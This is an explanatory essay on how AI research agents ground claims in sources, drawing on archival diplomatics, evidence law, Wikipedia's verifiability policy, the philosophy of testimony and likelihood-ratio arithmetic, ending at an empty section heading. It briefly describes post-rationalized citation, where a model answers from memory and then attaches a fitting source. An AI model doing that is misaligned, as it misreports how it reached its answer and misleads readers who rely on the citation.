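# What a source can and cannot show: grounding AI agents' claims when sources are missing, mistaken or planted

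## What a grounding requirement asks of an agent

In work on artificial intelligence, grounding means tying what a language model writes to documents that other people can consult. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. It can answer many questions from that training alone, and researchers call what it can state in this way parametric knowledge or, more plainly, model memory. A claim made from model memory gives the reader no source to check, and the model writes invented facts as fluently as those it learned in training. A common remedy is a grounding requirement, a rule that an agent (a language model that can take actions, such as running a web search) may state a claim only if it can point to a source for it.

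People who impose a grounding requirement generally want true answers, but the requirement gets them answers with sources attached. Those answers can still be false, because errors can enter at several points between the question and the finished answer.

### From a question to a cited answer

The simpler of the two main designs is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them. The software splits a collection of documents into passages in advance. When a question arrives, a search component ranks the passages by how well they match it and adds the best few to the model's input, each with a label. The model writes an answer with labels after its sentences, and the software turns the labels into links. In the basic design, the model generates a label the same way it generates any other word, and nothing forces the label to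 match the passage the sentence draws on.

*QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, places this design in a progression. Ordinary search engines return ranked pages for a person to read. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads the retrieved text instead. Research agents break a complicated request into intermediate goals, run their own queries, examine the results and write a response with citations. They decide for themselves when to search, what to open and what to cite. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey these systems in *Deep Research* and attribute the interest in them to the many open tasks that require several sources and checkable output, which a single prompt or standard retrieval cannot deliver. The products differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading,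 updating and synthesizing.

A spare formal description comes from *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), which gives the agent three tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a short list of titles, addresses and snippets. A fetch tool returns the content of one page. A stop tool ends the hunt. The agent searches and fetches repeatedly, and what it gathers forms an evidence pool, D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. The model, written f, then produces a report r from the question q and the pool:

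r = f(q, D)

The paper judges the report on factual grounding, G(r, D), consistency across sources, C(r, D), and completeness, U(r, q). The first two compare the report with the pool of sources, D, and the third compares it with the question, q. None of the three compares the report with the world outside the pool, so if every page in D gives the same wrong year, a report that repeats it can earn full marks.

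Neither design requires the model to keep to the documents. Even with ten pages in its input, it can still write a sentence from memory. A grounding requirement rules this out, at least in principle, because a claim without a source must be removed. It also shifts the burden of proof, since an auditor can ask for the page behind a doubtful claim instead of having to refute it.

### Five questions about a bridge

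In an invented case, a user asks a search agent whether the old bridge in a small town opened before 1930. The agent runs two searches and opens three pages: the county's register of historic structures, the town's tourism page and a local historian's blog. All three give the year 1928, but none explains where the year came from. The agent answers yes, the bridge opened in 1928, and links to the register, though nobody in the example yet knows the true date.

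Language models sometimes produce plausible addresses for pages that nobody ever published, so it matters whether a cited source exists. But an answer can be wrong even when its source is real. For example, an agent asked when an old bridge opened might link to a working page in a register, but take the date from that page's description of a newer bridge downstream, when the old bridge actually opened in 1931.

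A source *supports* a claim when a fair reader would find the claim in its text, stated or implied. A person or an automated test can check this by comparing the claim with the text. Suppose the register does have an entry for the old bridge that reads "opened 1928". The entry fully supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1928, even though the first traffic crossed in 1931. The clerk who compiled the entry took the year from the building contract.

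*Citation faithfulness* means that the cited source influenced the answer and doesn't merely match it. This is separate from whether the source supports the claim. The model may have had 1928 in memory, written its answer first and then attached the register because it seemed to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization. The register would still support the claim, but it would not have influenced the answer. Now suppose the agent had nothing in memory, took 1928 from the tourism page, cited that page, and would have given another year if the page had. That citation is faithful, even though the page's writer guessed the year.

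To check whether a source is what it purports to be, an examiner looks at its *provenance*, the record of where a claim or document came from and who has held it. Suppose the agent finds a scanned letter from 1930 in which the mayor tells the state government that the bridge opened the previous autumn. The signature is genuine, the archive can account for the letter since the day it arrived, and the mayor did write it. But the mayor also stood to collect a grant open only to bridges finished before 1930, and so had a reason to give a false date.

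Finally, a claim is *true* when things are as it describes, which for the bridge depends on when it actually opened. Because of the clerk's error, the agent's answer can pass every other check and still be false. The register entry is real and official, its wording matches the answer, and the agent relied on it, but the bridge opened in 1931. A claim can also be true when no source supports it. Suppose the bridge opened in 1927, but the newspaper that covered the ceremony folded and its files burned. The agent would find no page with a date and have nothing to cite, but it would still be true that the bridge opened before 1930.

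He and Yu (2026) formalize this separation in *Stored Is Not Supported*. The paper covers claims that an agent keeps in memory between sessions about itself, its user and the relationships around them. It doesn't cover general knowledge, such as facts about bridges, but the same logic applies. In the paper's notation, v is a claim in the agent's store, φ(v) is the proposition it carries, h is the current state of the store, and κ is the operator's policy on what counts as enough evidence. The sign ⇏ means "does not imply".

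| Non-implication | In words | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted(v, h) ⇏ True(φ(v)) | A claim can sit in the agent's store and be false. | The agent saved "1928" from the blog last week. |
| Authenticated(v) ⇏ True(φ(v)) | A claim can demonstrably come from its stated author and be false. | The mayor's letter |
| Supported(v, h; κ) ⇏ True(φ(v)) | A claim can satisfy the evidence policy and be false. | The register entry with the contract year |
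| ¬Supported(v, h; κ) ⇏ ¬True(φ(v)) | A claim can lack support and be true. | The 1927 opening that no surviving page records |

"Supported" here means more than that a text contains the claim. The chain of records behind the claim must satisfy the operator's whole policy, which may require independent origins and current dates. Even then, He and Yu do not take their mechanism to decide whether the claim is true. They also hold that a model's ability to generate a statement from memory gives the statement no standing among the claims the agent has accepted. The last row of the table leads to their rule that an agent without qualifying evidence may disclose that it has none on record but must "never assert falsity". In the bridge example, the agent may say "I found no opening date" but not "No, it did not open before 1930".

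All four lines rule out a guarantee but not a connection, so an entry in a county register is still a reason to believe the 1928 date.

### Archives and courts

Archivists have long faced this problem. In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if it was kept in a designated place, such as a temple or public archive, so people began depositing forgeries there to make them pass as authentic. Diplomatics, the critical study of documents, grew out of efforts to catch forgers, and the French Benedictine Jean Mabillon set out its basic rules in 1681. Early scholars assumed that a genuine document was also truthful. This was reasonable for the solemn charters they studied, because a royal or papal chancery was unlikely to put false information in them. The assumption failed once the field widened to all kinds of archival documents.

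In *Diplomatics*, Luciana Duranti calls the distinction between historical truth and juridical truth (roughly, what a document establishes in law) one of the discipline's pillars. She places the two in different logical categories and ranks neither above the other. Archivists accordingly distinguish three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic when a public authority has guaranteed it. It is diplomatically authentic when it follows the practice of its stated time and place and carries the signature of someone competent to issue it. It is historically authentic when what it reports is true. A document can have any of these without the others. For example, a birth certificate that a registry issued in the proper form but with the wrong date of birth is legally and diplomatically authentic, but not historically authentic.

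People in the Middle Ages often forged documents that recorded the truth. When fire or war destroyed the charters that proved someone's rights, the owner would write replacements with the same content and a counterfeit seal. So a failed provenance check does not refute a claim, just as a successful one does not prove it.

United States federal courts distinguish authenticating an item from accepting what is in it. Under *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, a party who offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. In the notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2002), the advisory committee observed that authentication "by no means assures admission of an item into evidence", because other bars may remain. Its example was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Even if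 a document is admitted, the jury may disbelieve it.

*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article on electronic evidence, gives the example of a text message saying that Tammy saw Dan shoot a bank guard. A technician's certificate can establish which phones exchanged the message and when, but not whether the statement about the shooting is true, and Dan can still object to that statement as hearsay. The article also discusses *United States v. Browne*, a prosecution that relied on Facebook chats. The appeals court held that Facebook's business records could confirm that chats took place between particular accounts at particular times. The records could not confirm the content of the chats, because Facebook neither verified nor relied on what its users wrote. Similarly, an agent's log of the pages it fetched can show that the agent opened the county register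 at ten past four, but it can't establish when the bridge opened.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, has had a grounding requirement for its human writers since 2003. For years its policy included the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (2008) describes two readings of this sentence, as a postmodern view of truth or as a practical concession to the kind of project Wikipedia is. The history favours the practical reading.

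Simson Garfinkel's article *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) traces the rule to the fact that Wikipedia cannot tell who its editors are. His example is the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose entry kept describing him as a film director because he had made one short experimental film in the 1990s. Lanier reported that whenever the entry was corrected, somebody changed it back within a day, and other editors could not tell the real Lanier from a vandal. The editors accepted the correction after the website Edge published an essay in which he complained about the error. Lanier had known the facts of his own career all along, and the essay only gave other people something to check his statement against. Garfinkel is not entirely reassured, since many publications check no facts, and others just call the subject of the article and ask.

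Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia, told Garfinkel that contributors first added references more to satisfy one another than to help readers. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, a blog post defending the site's verifiability rule, similarly argues that editors can achieve verifiability, and that without it they would have no basis for arguing over what to believe. The post quotes a Wikipedia essay that compares the policy to a court's rules of evidence, which don't imply that the court lacks respect for truth.

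Many editors disliked the slogan anyway. Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011) records a debate over a proposal to move it out of the policy's opening lines and explain it properly. One supporter of the change complained that under the existing wording, "PUBLISHED FALSEHOOD" was perfectly fine. Another described newcomers who are scolded, read the policy's first sentence, conclude that Wikipedia does not care about truth, and leave. A third argued that a source is unreliable on any point it gets wrong, however reliable it may be elsewhere. The most damaging complaint was that when editors tried to assess a source by looking for factual mistakes in it, others used the slogan to shut down the discussion. This discouraged the checking that the policy was meant to make possible. Some supporters of the change still liked the phrase, and one compared it to a koan, attractive but out of place on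 the first line of a policy.

Editors also wrote essays against the literal reading. Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth* says that a claim must be verifiable but that this is not enough, because articles have picked up wrong information from reliable publications. It advises editors to look up the source's own sources. *Verifiable but not false* distinguishes being true to one's sources from being true to the facts. If five newspapers repeat an early error about an event, an editor who knows of the later correction should not repeat the error.

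By April 2024, the slogan appeared only in a footnote to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which now opened by defining verifiability as other people's ability to check that information comes from a reliable source. The obligation was just as strict, and an editor who is certain of a fact still has to wait until a reliable source has published it. The cited source must contain the information explicitly. Editors also may not combine several sources to reach a new conclusion, though much of what people want research agents to do is combine sources in this way.

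Under the policy, verifiability also does not guarantee inclusion, so editors may leave out a sourced statement that they have good reason to think false. They still may not add an unsourced statement, even if they know it to be true. An agent under the same rule could drop 1928 from its answer about the bridge if it found grounds to distrust the register. But it could not give 1931 instead on the word of a user whose grandmother cut the ribbon until somebody published the grandmother's account.

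## How much a source's word is worth

An entry in a county register gives an agent a reason to believe that the old bridge opened in 1928. It is harder to judge how good that reason is, because the agent can't observe the opening itself. The agent is relying on what philosophers call *testimony*, which is any statement, written or spoken, by which one party tells another that something is so. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), testimony gives people beliefs much as perception and memory do, but it also depends on what another person observed and decided to pass on. The register could be wrong because a clerk misread a file or a mayor lied.

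### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people trust witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Nothing in a report itself ties it to the event it describes. People learn from experience that others mostly remember well, lean towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie, and without that experience they would have no reason to believe anyone. Hume thought trust should therefore vary with experience, and should drop when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. Philosophers call this view *reductionism*, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. A hearer perceives that somebody made a statement, remembers that such statements have generally been right, and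 infers that this one probably is too.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid started from trust instead. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes passages from 1764 in which Reid says that God planted two principles in human nature. The first is a tendency to tell the truth, which Reid thought was present even in the greatest liars, since they tell a hundred truths for every lie. The second is a tendency to believe what people tell us, which he thought had no limit in children until they met with deceit. Modern *anti-reductionists*, who need not share Reid's theology, hold that a hearer may believe a statement without evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as the hearer has no good reason to doubt it.

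The main objection to Hume is that he asks too much. C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* (1992) did much to revive the subject, argued that nobody could collect the evidence Hume requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates this with a chain of informants. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, I ask Bill, and to find out about Bill, I ask Carly. To find out about Carly, I must go back to Alice or find a fourth person. I could check the facts myself, but no one has time to confirm a large share of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. Coady preferred to treat testimony as a source of knowledge alongside perception, memory and inference. If someone asks how you know something, "Jones told me" is as proper an answer as "I saw it".

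In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker concedes that the prospects for justifying testimony in general look hopeless, but argues that a hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement on this occasion. As a first approximation, she counts a speaker as trustworthy if the claim would be true were the speaker to assert it on that occasion. The hearer's evidence for this must concern the speaker. If the hearer's only evidence is that they already know the claim, the speaker's word adds nothing. Likewise, when an agent trusts the register about 1928 because its model memory already held 1928, citing the register adds no support for the claim.

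Fricker calls the default right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In one case against it, a reader finds a post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In another, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt or believe either text, and believing it anyway looks irrational.

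Anti-reductionists reply that the right to trust a speaker was always conditional on having no reason to doubt them. Some add that hearers must also watch for such reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives an example of how quickly one can appear. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, and you believe the descriptions. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This discovery outweighs any default right to trust the speaker, whichever theory of that right is correct.

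Fricker's local version also has problems. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable, and a traveller in a new country seems right to believe a stranger's directions to the hotel. Psychologists have also found that people are poor at spotting false statements, which undermines the idea that hearers can vet speakers case by case. One reply holds only adults to the standard. For the traveller, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), lists background evidence that every competent speaker has: people rarely gain by lying to strangers about directions, liars risk their reputations, and listeners dismiss wildly implausible statements anyway.

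Much of this background evidence is weaker on the web. The older entry notes that reputation and sanctions restrain people far less in large communities where they can stay anonymous. An agent reading an unsigned page therefore has less to go on than a traveller at a street corner, and Fricker's demand for particular evidence suits its situation better than Reid's readiness to trust. But the agent can't meet the strict form of that demand, which requires reasons for trust that don't themselves rest on testimony. It can redo a sum or run a program, but nearly everything else it might use to check a page is another page. Some default trust is therefore unavoidable, and whoever sets the grounding requirement has to decide which kinds of source should get it.

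### The teacher who does not believe the lesson

On the *transmission view*, a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge, so a true claim can't give a reader knowledge if the source's author doesn't believe it. Defenders of the view compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew.

Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher, Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her commitments keep her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She still teaches it to her fourth-grade class, and the pupils believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils now know something Stella doesn't, because knowledge requires belief. If so, testimony can create knowledge as well as pass it on. Someone who thinks testimony only passes knowledge on might answer that the knowledge came from the textbooks and Stella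 merely relayed it, but this answer gives up the requirement that the speaker must know.

The case gives someone auditing an agent reason to check how a statement was produced rather than what its author believes. If a tourism officer copies a date accurately from an engineer's log, the date is as good as the log, even if the officer has no opinion about bridges. A reliable source can also say something without a good basis and happen to be right. In a pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred when he tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he has made it up, for the first time in their friendship, and Barney happens to have been there. Wilma's belief is true in both versions, but only by luck in the second. An agent that repeats a tourism page's guess about the bridge is lucky in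 the same way if the guess is right.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output is testimony at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) surveys a small literature in which many authors hold that chatbots make assertions, while critics object that asserting something involves deciding to say it, and that models may never decide anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Yet they accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output.

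In practice, however, when a model gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, people may check the date, adjust their trust to the topic or look for corroboration. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that they do the same with any informant. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the middle position that a model inherits the products of testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because it takes no responsibility for what it produces. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of testimony more consistently than the identity or provenance of the sources. If so, a model can retain a fact but lose any record of who vouched for it.

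The dispute matters most for responsibility. Some philosophers hold that a speaker's assurance is what gives the hearer the right to believe, and on that view a model that can't assure anyone of anything gives a hearer very little reason to believe it. Lackey objects with the example of an eavesdropper. If a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears, only you have received an assurance, but she seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. So the strength of the evidence apparently doesn't depend on the assurance. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* suggests that it may depend only on whether some earlier state of information reliably produces the sentence. If so, a reader can assess a model's statement much as they would a thermometer reading, whatever philosophers call it.

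### Choosing between experts

An agent often finds two sources that disagree on a matter it can't settle itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to proceed, assessing the issue or assessing the people who testify about it. The first is extremely unpromising for a layperson, who lacks the experts' training. Goldman's paper concerns the second and lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use.

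The first is the experts' arguments. A layperson usually can't judge the technical premises, but may notice that one expert offers a rebuttal to every point the other makes, while the other offers none. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them.

Agreement from other experts supports a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, so people who copy a leader add no evidence beyond the leader's own word. Credentials and ratings are related evidence because they record that established experts found someone competent.

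Interests can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a layperson to see, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Laypeople can score many of an expert's old answers, because claims that once took expertise to check often become easy to check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have a method that others lack, and any students they train probably have some of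 it too.

| Evidence | What an agent can collect |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The published exchange, including which objections went unanswered. Polished prose counts for little. |
| Agreement | A count of who agrees, easily. Whether they reached the view separately takes further tracing. |
| Credentials and ratings | Degrees, posts, accreditation and published appraisals |
| Interests | Funding statements, ownership and paid work, where someone has disclosed them |
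| Track record | Earlier predictions and claims that later events or better records have settled |

Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record, but a search agent can often check a source's record. For the bridge, it could compare the dates of twenty other entries in the county register with newspaper reports of the opening ceremonies. If many entries run two or three years early, the agent has found the clerk's habit of copying the year from the contract, which is better evidence of how reliable the register is than any official seal.

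### The arithmetic of one report

A short formula turns evidence about a source into a degree of belief in a claim. It uses odds, which compare how likely the claim is to be true with how likely it is to be false. Odds of 1 to 9 mean the claim has a one in ten chance of being true.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) ÷ P(report | claim false)

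The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Goldman uses the same ratio to work out how much an expert's opinion is worth.

Suppose the local historian reports claims like "the bridge opened before 1930" 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. (The figures are invented.) The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the agent had no leaning either way, the prior odds were 1 to 1. The historian's report raises them to 4 to 1, so the claim is now 80% likely.

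Now suppose the bridge has a design that builders rarely used before 1930, so only one in ten such bridges is that old. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same report raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Counting bridges gives the same result. Of 100 bridges with this design, 10 opened before 1930, and the historian reports 8 of them as early. The other 90 opened later, but he reports 18 of those as early too. Of his 26 reports of an early opening, 8 are right and 18 are wrong, even though he is as reliable as before.

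Hume held that an improbable event needs stronger testimony, and that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the miracle to have happened. In terms of odds, a report makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, the ratio must be above 9, so the historian's report, with a ratio of 4, is not enough.

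The two rates don't contribute equally, as a few invented sources show.

| Reports the claim if true | Reports the claim if false | Ratio | From even odds | From 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 95% | 90% | about 1.06 | 51% | 10% |

A source that never misses a true claim is only slightly more informative than the historian, but one that cuts its false reports from 20% to 5% is four times as informative. The last row could describe the mayor in the grant case. He would have been almost as likely to tell the state government that the bridge opened before 1930 if it hadn't, so his letter is nearly worthless as evidence of the date.

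Provenance helps only by improving the agent's estimates of these two rates. The mayor's signature and the archive's custody records rule out forgery, which is one way the letter could exist even if the claim were false, but the mayor may still have had a motive to lie. If the agent also learned that inspectors visited every bridge before paying a grant, it should lower its estimate of the false-report rate, since a lie would probably have failed. The rates also depend on both the source and the claim. If a register dates a bridge's contract to 1928, it is a poor guide to whether the bridge opened before 1930 but an excellent guide to whether it opened before 1950.

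Labels such as "official" or "verified" need the same scrutiny. The strongest wording in the test prompts of *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes a wrong answer to "the verified source" without identifying the source or who verified it. In that case, "verified" is itself a report, with its own two rates.

An agent will rarely have good figures for either rate, so it must choose a starting ratio, which is where Hume and Reid's dispute matters. A follower of Hume would give an unchecked source a ratio near 1 until observation justified a higher one. A follower of Reid would start well above 1 and lower the ratio on finding a reason to doubt the source. We can use the formula to work out what follows from each starting ratio, but not to choose between them.

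### Judging a statement by its source

If the arithmetic is right, an agent should treat the same sentence differently depending on who wrote it. Doing so can look like prejudice, and sometimes is. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) separates proper from improper cases by distinguishing verification from testimony. In verification, readers can inspect everything that bears on the claim, as with a mathematical proof, so they should follow a *source-independent* norm and judge the content alone. In testimony, readers can't check the claim directly, so a *source-attending* norm lets them count the speaker's expertise, access and incentives as evidence. If they ignored the source, they would give the mayor's statement and a disinterested surveyor's the same likelihood ratio.

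Many answers mix testimony with reasoning that a reader can check. If an agent writes that the bridge opened in 1928 and so turned 98 in 2026, a reader can check the subtraction, but the opening year is testimony. Loi recommends assessing the two parts separately and showing the division so that a user can dispute it.

The models Loi tested did not reliably keep such questions apart. In an exploratory audit, models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1, with the same text attributed to different people. One argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, scored 0.65 with no author and 0.60 under the name of a Social Democratic leader. The model's explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with the party's usual stance. In another run, a surprising author had the opposite effect. A text calling for reform of the same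 limit scored 0.10 higher, at 0.75, when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism, because the model treated his apparent change of mind as a sign of a strong case.

These ratings came from successive turns of single conversations, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Loi therefore ran a preregistered study with 2,976 usable ratings, each from a separate request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.742 with CODEPINK as the stated source and 0.721 with College Republicans. If the model had generally favored one group, the gap would have been similar for both arguments. Loi suggests that the model marked an argument down when it didn't fit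 the supposed author, though the study could not isolate this as the cause.

An unexpected author may be a reason to doubt the attribution, but it doesn't weaken the argument. Loi wants systems to assess separately whether the stated source made the statement, how credible that source is on the subject, and how good the reasoning is. A source that speaks against its own interest may even deserve more trust. So a drug company's unfavourable report on its own product should count for more than a favourable one, if the report is genuine and the company stood to lose by it.

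Loi doubts that anyone can write the rules for this in advance, because people and institutions differ so much in what they risk by speaking out. He would have systems reason about each case and give their reasons. An auditor would then have to review judgments instead of applying a simple test, and Loi cautions that a model's written explanation may not match the computation that produced its score. A system may also be prejudiced if its idea of what a source would normally say comes from stereotypes. To guard against this, Loi would require systems to base that expectation on documented commitments and track records, which an auditor can look up.

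## Deciding which claims need a source, and what to do when none exists

An agent can weigh an expert's track record or a mayor's motives only after it has found someone who made the claim. For many true claims, it finds either nobody or thousands of pages that repeat the claim, none more authoritative than the rest. These claims lack a *canonical origin*, a single recognised place where somebody first or officially recorded the fact. For example, the advice never to pour water on burning oil has no canonical origin, whereas a date of birth usually has one in a civil register.

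### Claims with no canonical origin

Claims lack a source for different reasons, and the reason affects what an agent can offer instead. The bridge examples here are invented, as before.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why there is nothing to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | People walk more carefully on ice. | Everybody knows it, so few people bother to write it down. |
| Local and oral knowledge | The rules of a village children's game | The people who know the rules never published them. |
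| Practical know-how | How to tell when fruit is ready for brewing | People learn it by watching and trying. |
| Conclusion from several sources | The bridge is older than the mill. | One page dates the bridge and another the mill, but no page compares them. |
| General statement about many cases | Most bridges in the county have no recorded opening date. | Each bridge has its own entry, and nobody has published a count. |
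| Negative claim | No study has found that the bridge's paint harms fish. | Authors rarely publish a list of what doesn't exist. |
| Fact whose first record is lost | The bridge opened in 1927. | The newspaper that covered the ceremony folded and its files burned. |

An agent can fill some of these gaps itself. For instance, it can count the undated entries in the county register and show how it counted. It can't do that for a game that only villagers remember. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) sorts knowledge by where a model could get it. One category covers what only people hold, which a model can reach only by questioning them. Another covers what nobody knows yet and only a new experiment could reveal.

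Negative claims are easy to misread. "No study has found that the paint harms fish" is true if ten studies looked for harm and found none, but it is also true if nobody ever looked. An agent that has only run a search can't be sure even that the sentence is true, because its search may have missed a relevant study.

### When Wikipedia waives the citation

Wikipedia's editors must be able to verify everything in an article, but they need an inline citation only for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Wikipedia's essay on verifying different types of statement, which is advice and not policy, ties the required strength of sourcing to how much people dispute a statement. An uncontested statement needs only weak sourcing or even none, though it should be removed if someone questions it in good faith. A friendly disagreement raises the standard to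 medium and a heated or unresolved one raises it to high, but gossip is excluded whatever its source.

The essay says that a U.S. quarter is one inch in diameter, as an example of a plain fact that almost any source can settle. The United States Mint's figure is 0.955 inches. Nobody disputes the one-inch figure because it is close enough for most purposes, but someone designing a coin slot would need a more precise one. Whether a claim needs a source therefore depends on what the reader will do with it as well as on whether anyone disagrees.

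In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied the citation rules of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias and asked 36 editors to mark which sentences needed a citation and why. Editors wanted citations for quotations, statistics, surprising or controversial claims, claims about people's opinions or private lives, scientific claims, and historical facts that aren't common knowledge. They did not require them for common knowledge, for the plot of a book or film that is the article's subject, or for statements that the article supports elsewhere. In a later round, English-language editors judged that 255 sentences needed a citation and 80 did not. History, quotations and science accounted for roughly 80% of the reasons for citing.

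Most of these exemptions concern where the citation goes. The source for a plot summary is the book itself, and the source for a sentence in the introduction is cited further down the page. Only common knowledge needs no source at all.

Redi and colleagues also trained a model to predict which sentences need citations. It reached an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 would mean that it missed nothing and raised no false alarms. An operator could use a classifier like this to decide where an agent must cite, but its predictions would reflect the standards of editors, who can be more lenient. Any reader of an article can challenge a claim that an editor wrongly treated as common knowledge, whereas an agent's answer may have only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer.

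An operator should therefore make fewer exceptions than Wikipedia does. A reasonable rule would require a source for the kinds of claim on the editors' list and anything else the user's decision depends on. It would exempt common knowledge until the user questions it.

### Interviews as sources

Exemptions don't help when insiders know something that outsiders would question. Noam Cohen gave an example in his New York Times article *When Knowledge Isn't Written, Does It Still Count?* (2011). The Malayalam-language Wikipedia had an article on dabba kali, a children's game from the Indian state of Kerala, with photographs, a drawing and detailed rules but no sources. Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had no doubt that the English edition would have deleted it. Cohen wrote that 40 million people had played the game as children, but the project's own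 account gives the same figure for the number of Malayalam speakers, so it is probably not a count of players.

Prabhala traced the problem to publishing. According to the Centre for Internet & Society's *People are Knowledge*, the United Kingdom produced one book for every 372 people in 2005, South Africa one for every 7,869 and India one for every 11,371. With money from the foundation, Prabhala and several Wikipedia editors interviewed people in a South African village and, by telephone, in Kerala. They uploaded the recordings and transcripts to Wikimedia's media archive and cited them in articles. The project covered Malayalam, Hindi and Northern Sotho.

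Heather Ford, in *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed*, followed what happened to an article on surr, a team game once popular with children in northern Indian villages. The article cited interviews with two public servants who had experience of the game. One editor objected that an interviewee was "simply a layperson". Ziko van Dijk, a long-time contributor with a doctorate in history, argued that witnesses are unreliable, that one man's account may not hold outside his surroundings, and that scholars should record and compare several accounts. Ting Chen, who had chaired the foundation's board, replied that scholars can't pay attention to everything.

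The mailing-list debate ended in under a week without a consensus. Opponents tagged the article with warnings, deleted text and removed the links to the recordings. By the time of Ford's study, the only linked citation was a newspaper article about surr.

Another editor, commenting on The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), thought that any oral citation broke the verifiability policy. Someone replied that a reliable recording would be enough. The reply seems right, because anyone can play a recording and check what the speaker said. Van Dijk's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns what the account is evidence for. An interview with a man who played surr as a boy can support a claim about the rules in his village, but a claim about how children played it across northern India needs accounts from other places.

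Recordings also capture skills badly. When a South African villager, Philipine Moremi, described how to brew a drink called morula, she kept telling her interviewers it would be best to show them. Her transcript gives the order of the steps but not how to judge when the fruit is ready.

Wiki Education's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) reports on a panel where speakers still counted the secondary-source policy among Wikipedia's limitations for groups that academic publishing has neglected. Academic authors have often had to cite an Indigenous elder's teaching as a "personal communication", which typically doesn't appear in the reference list. The science magazine Eos describes a librarian's effort to replace this practice with fuller citation templates for Indigenous oral teachings.

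Tests of language models have the same bias towards writing. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited 4,326 benchmark questions, all in English. In every case examined, the accepted answer depended on a written record that oral tradition could not supply. An operator therefore can't use a high score on such questions to judge how an agent handles a game like surr.

### Forgotten evidence

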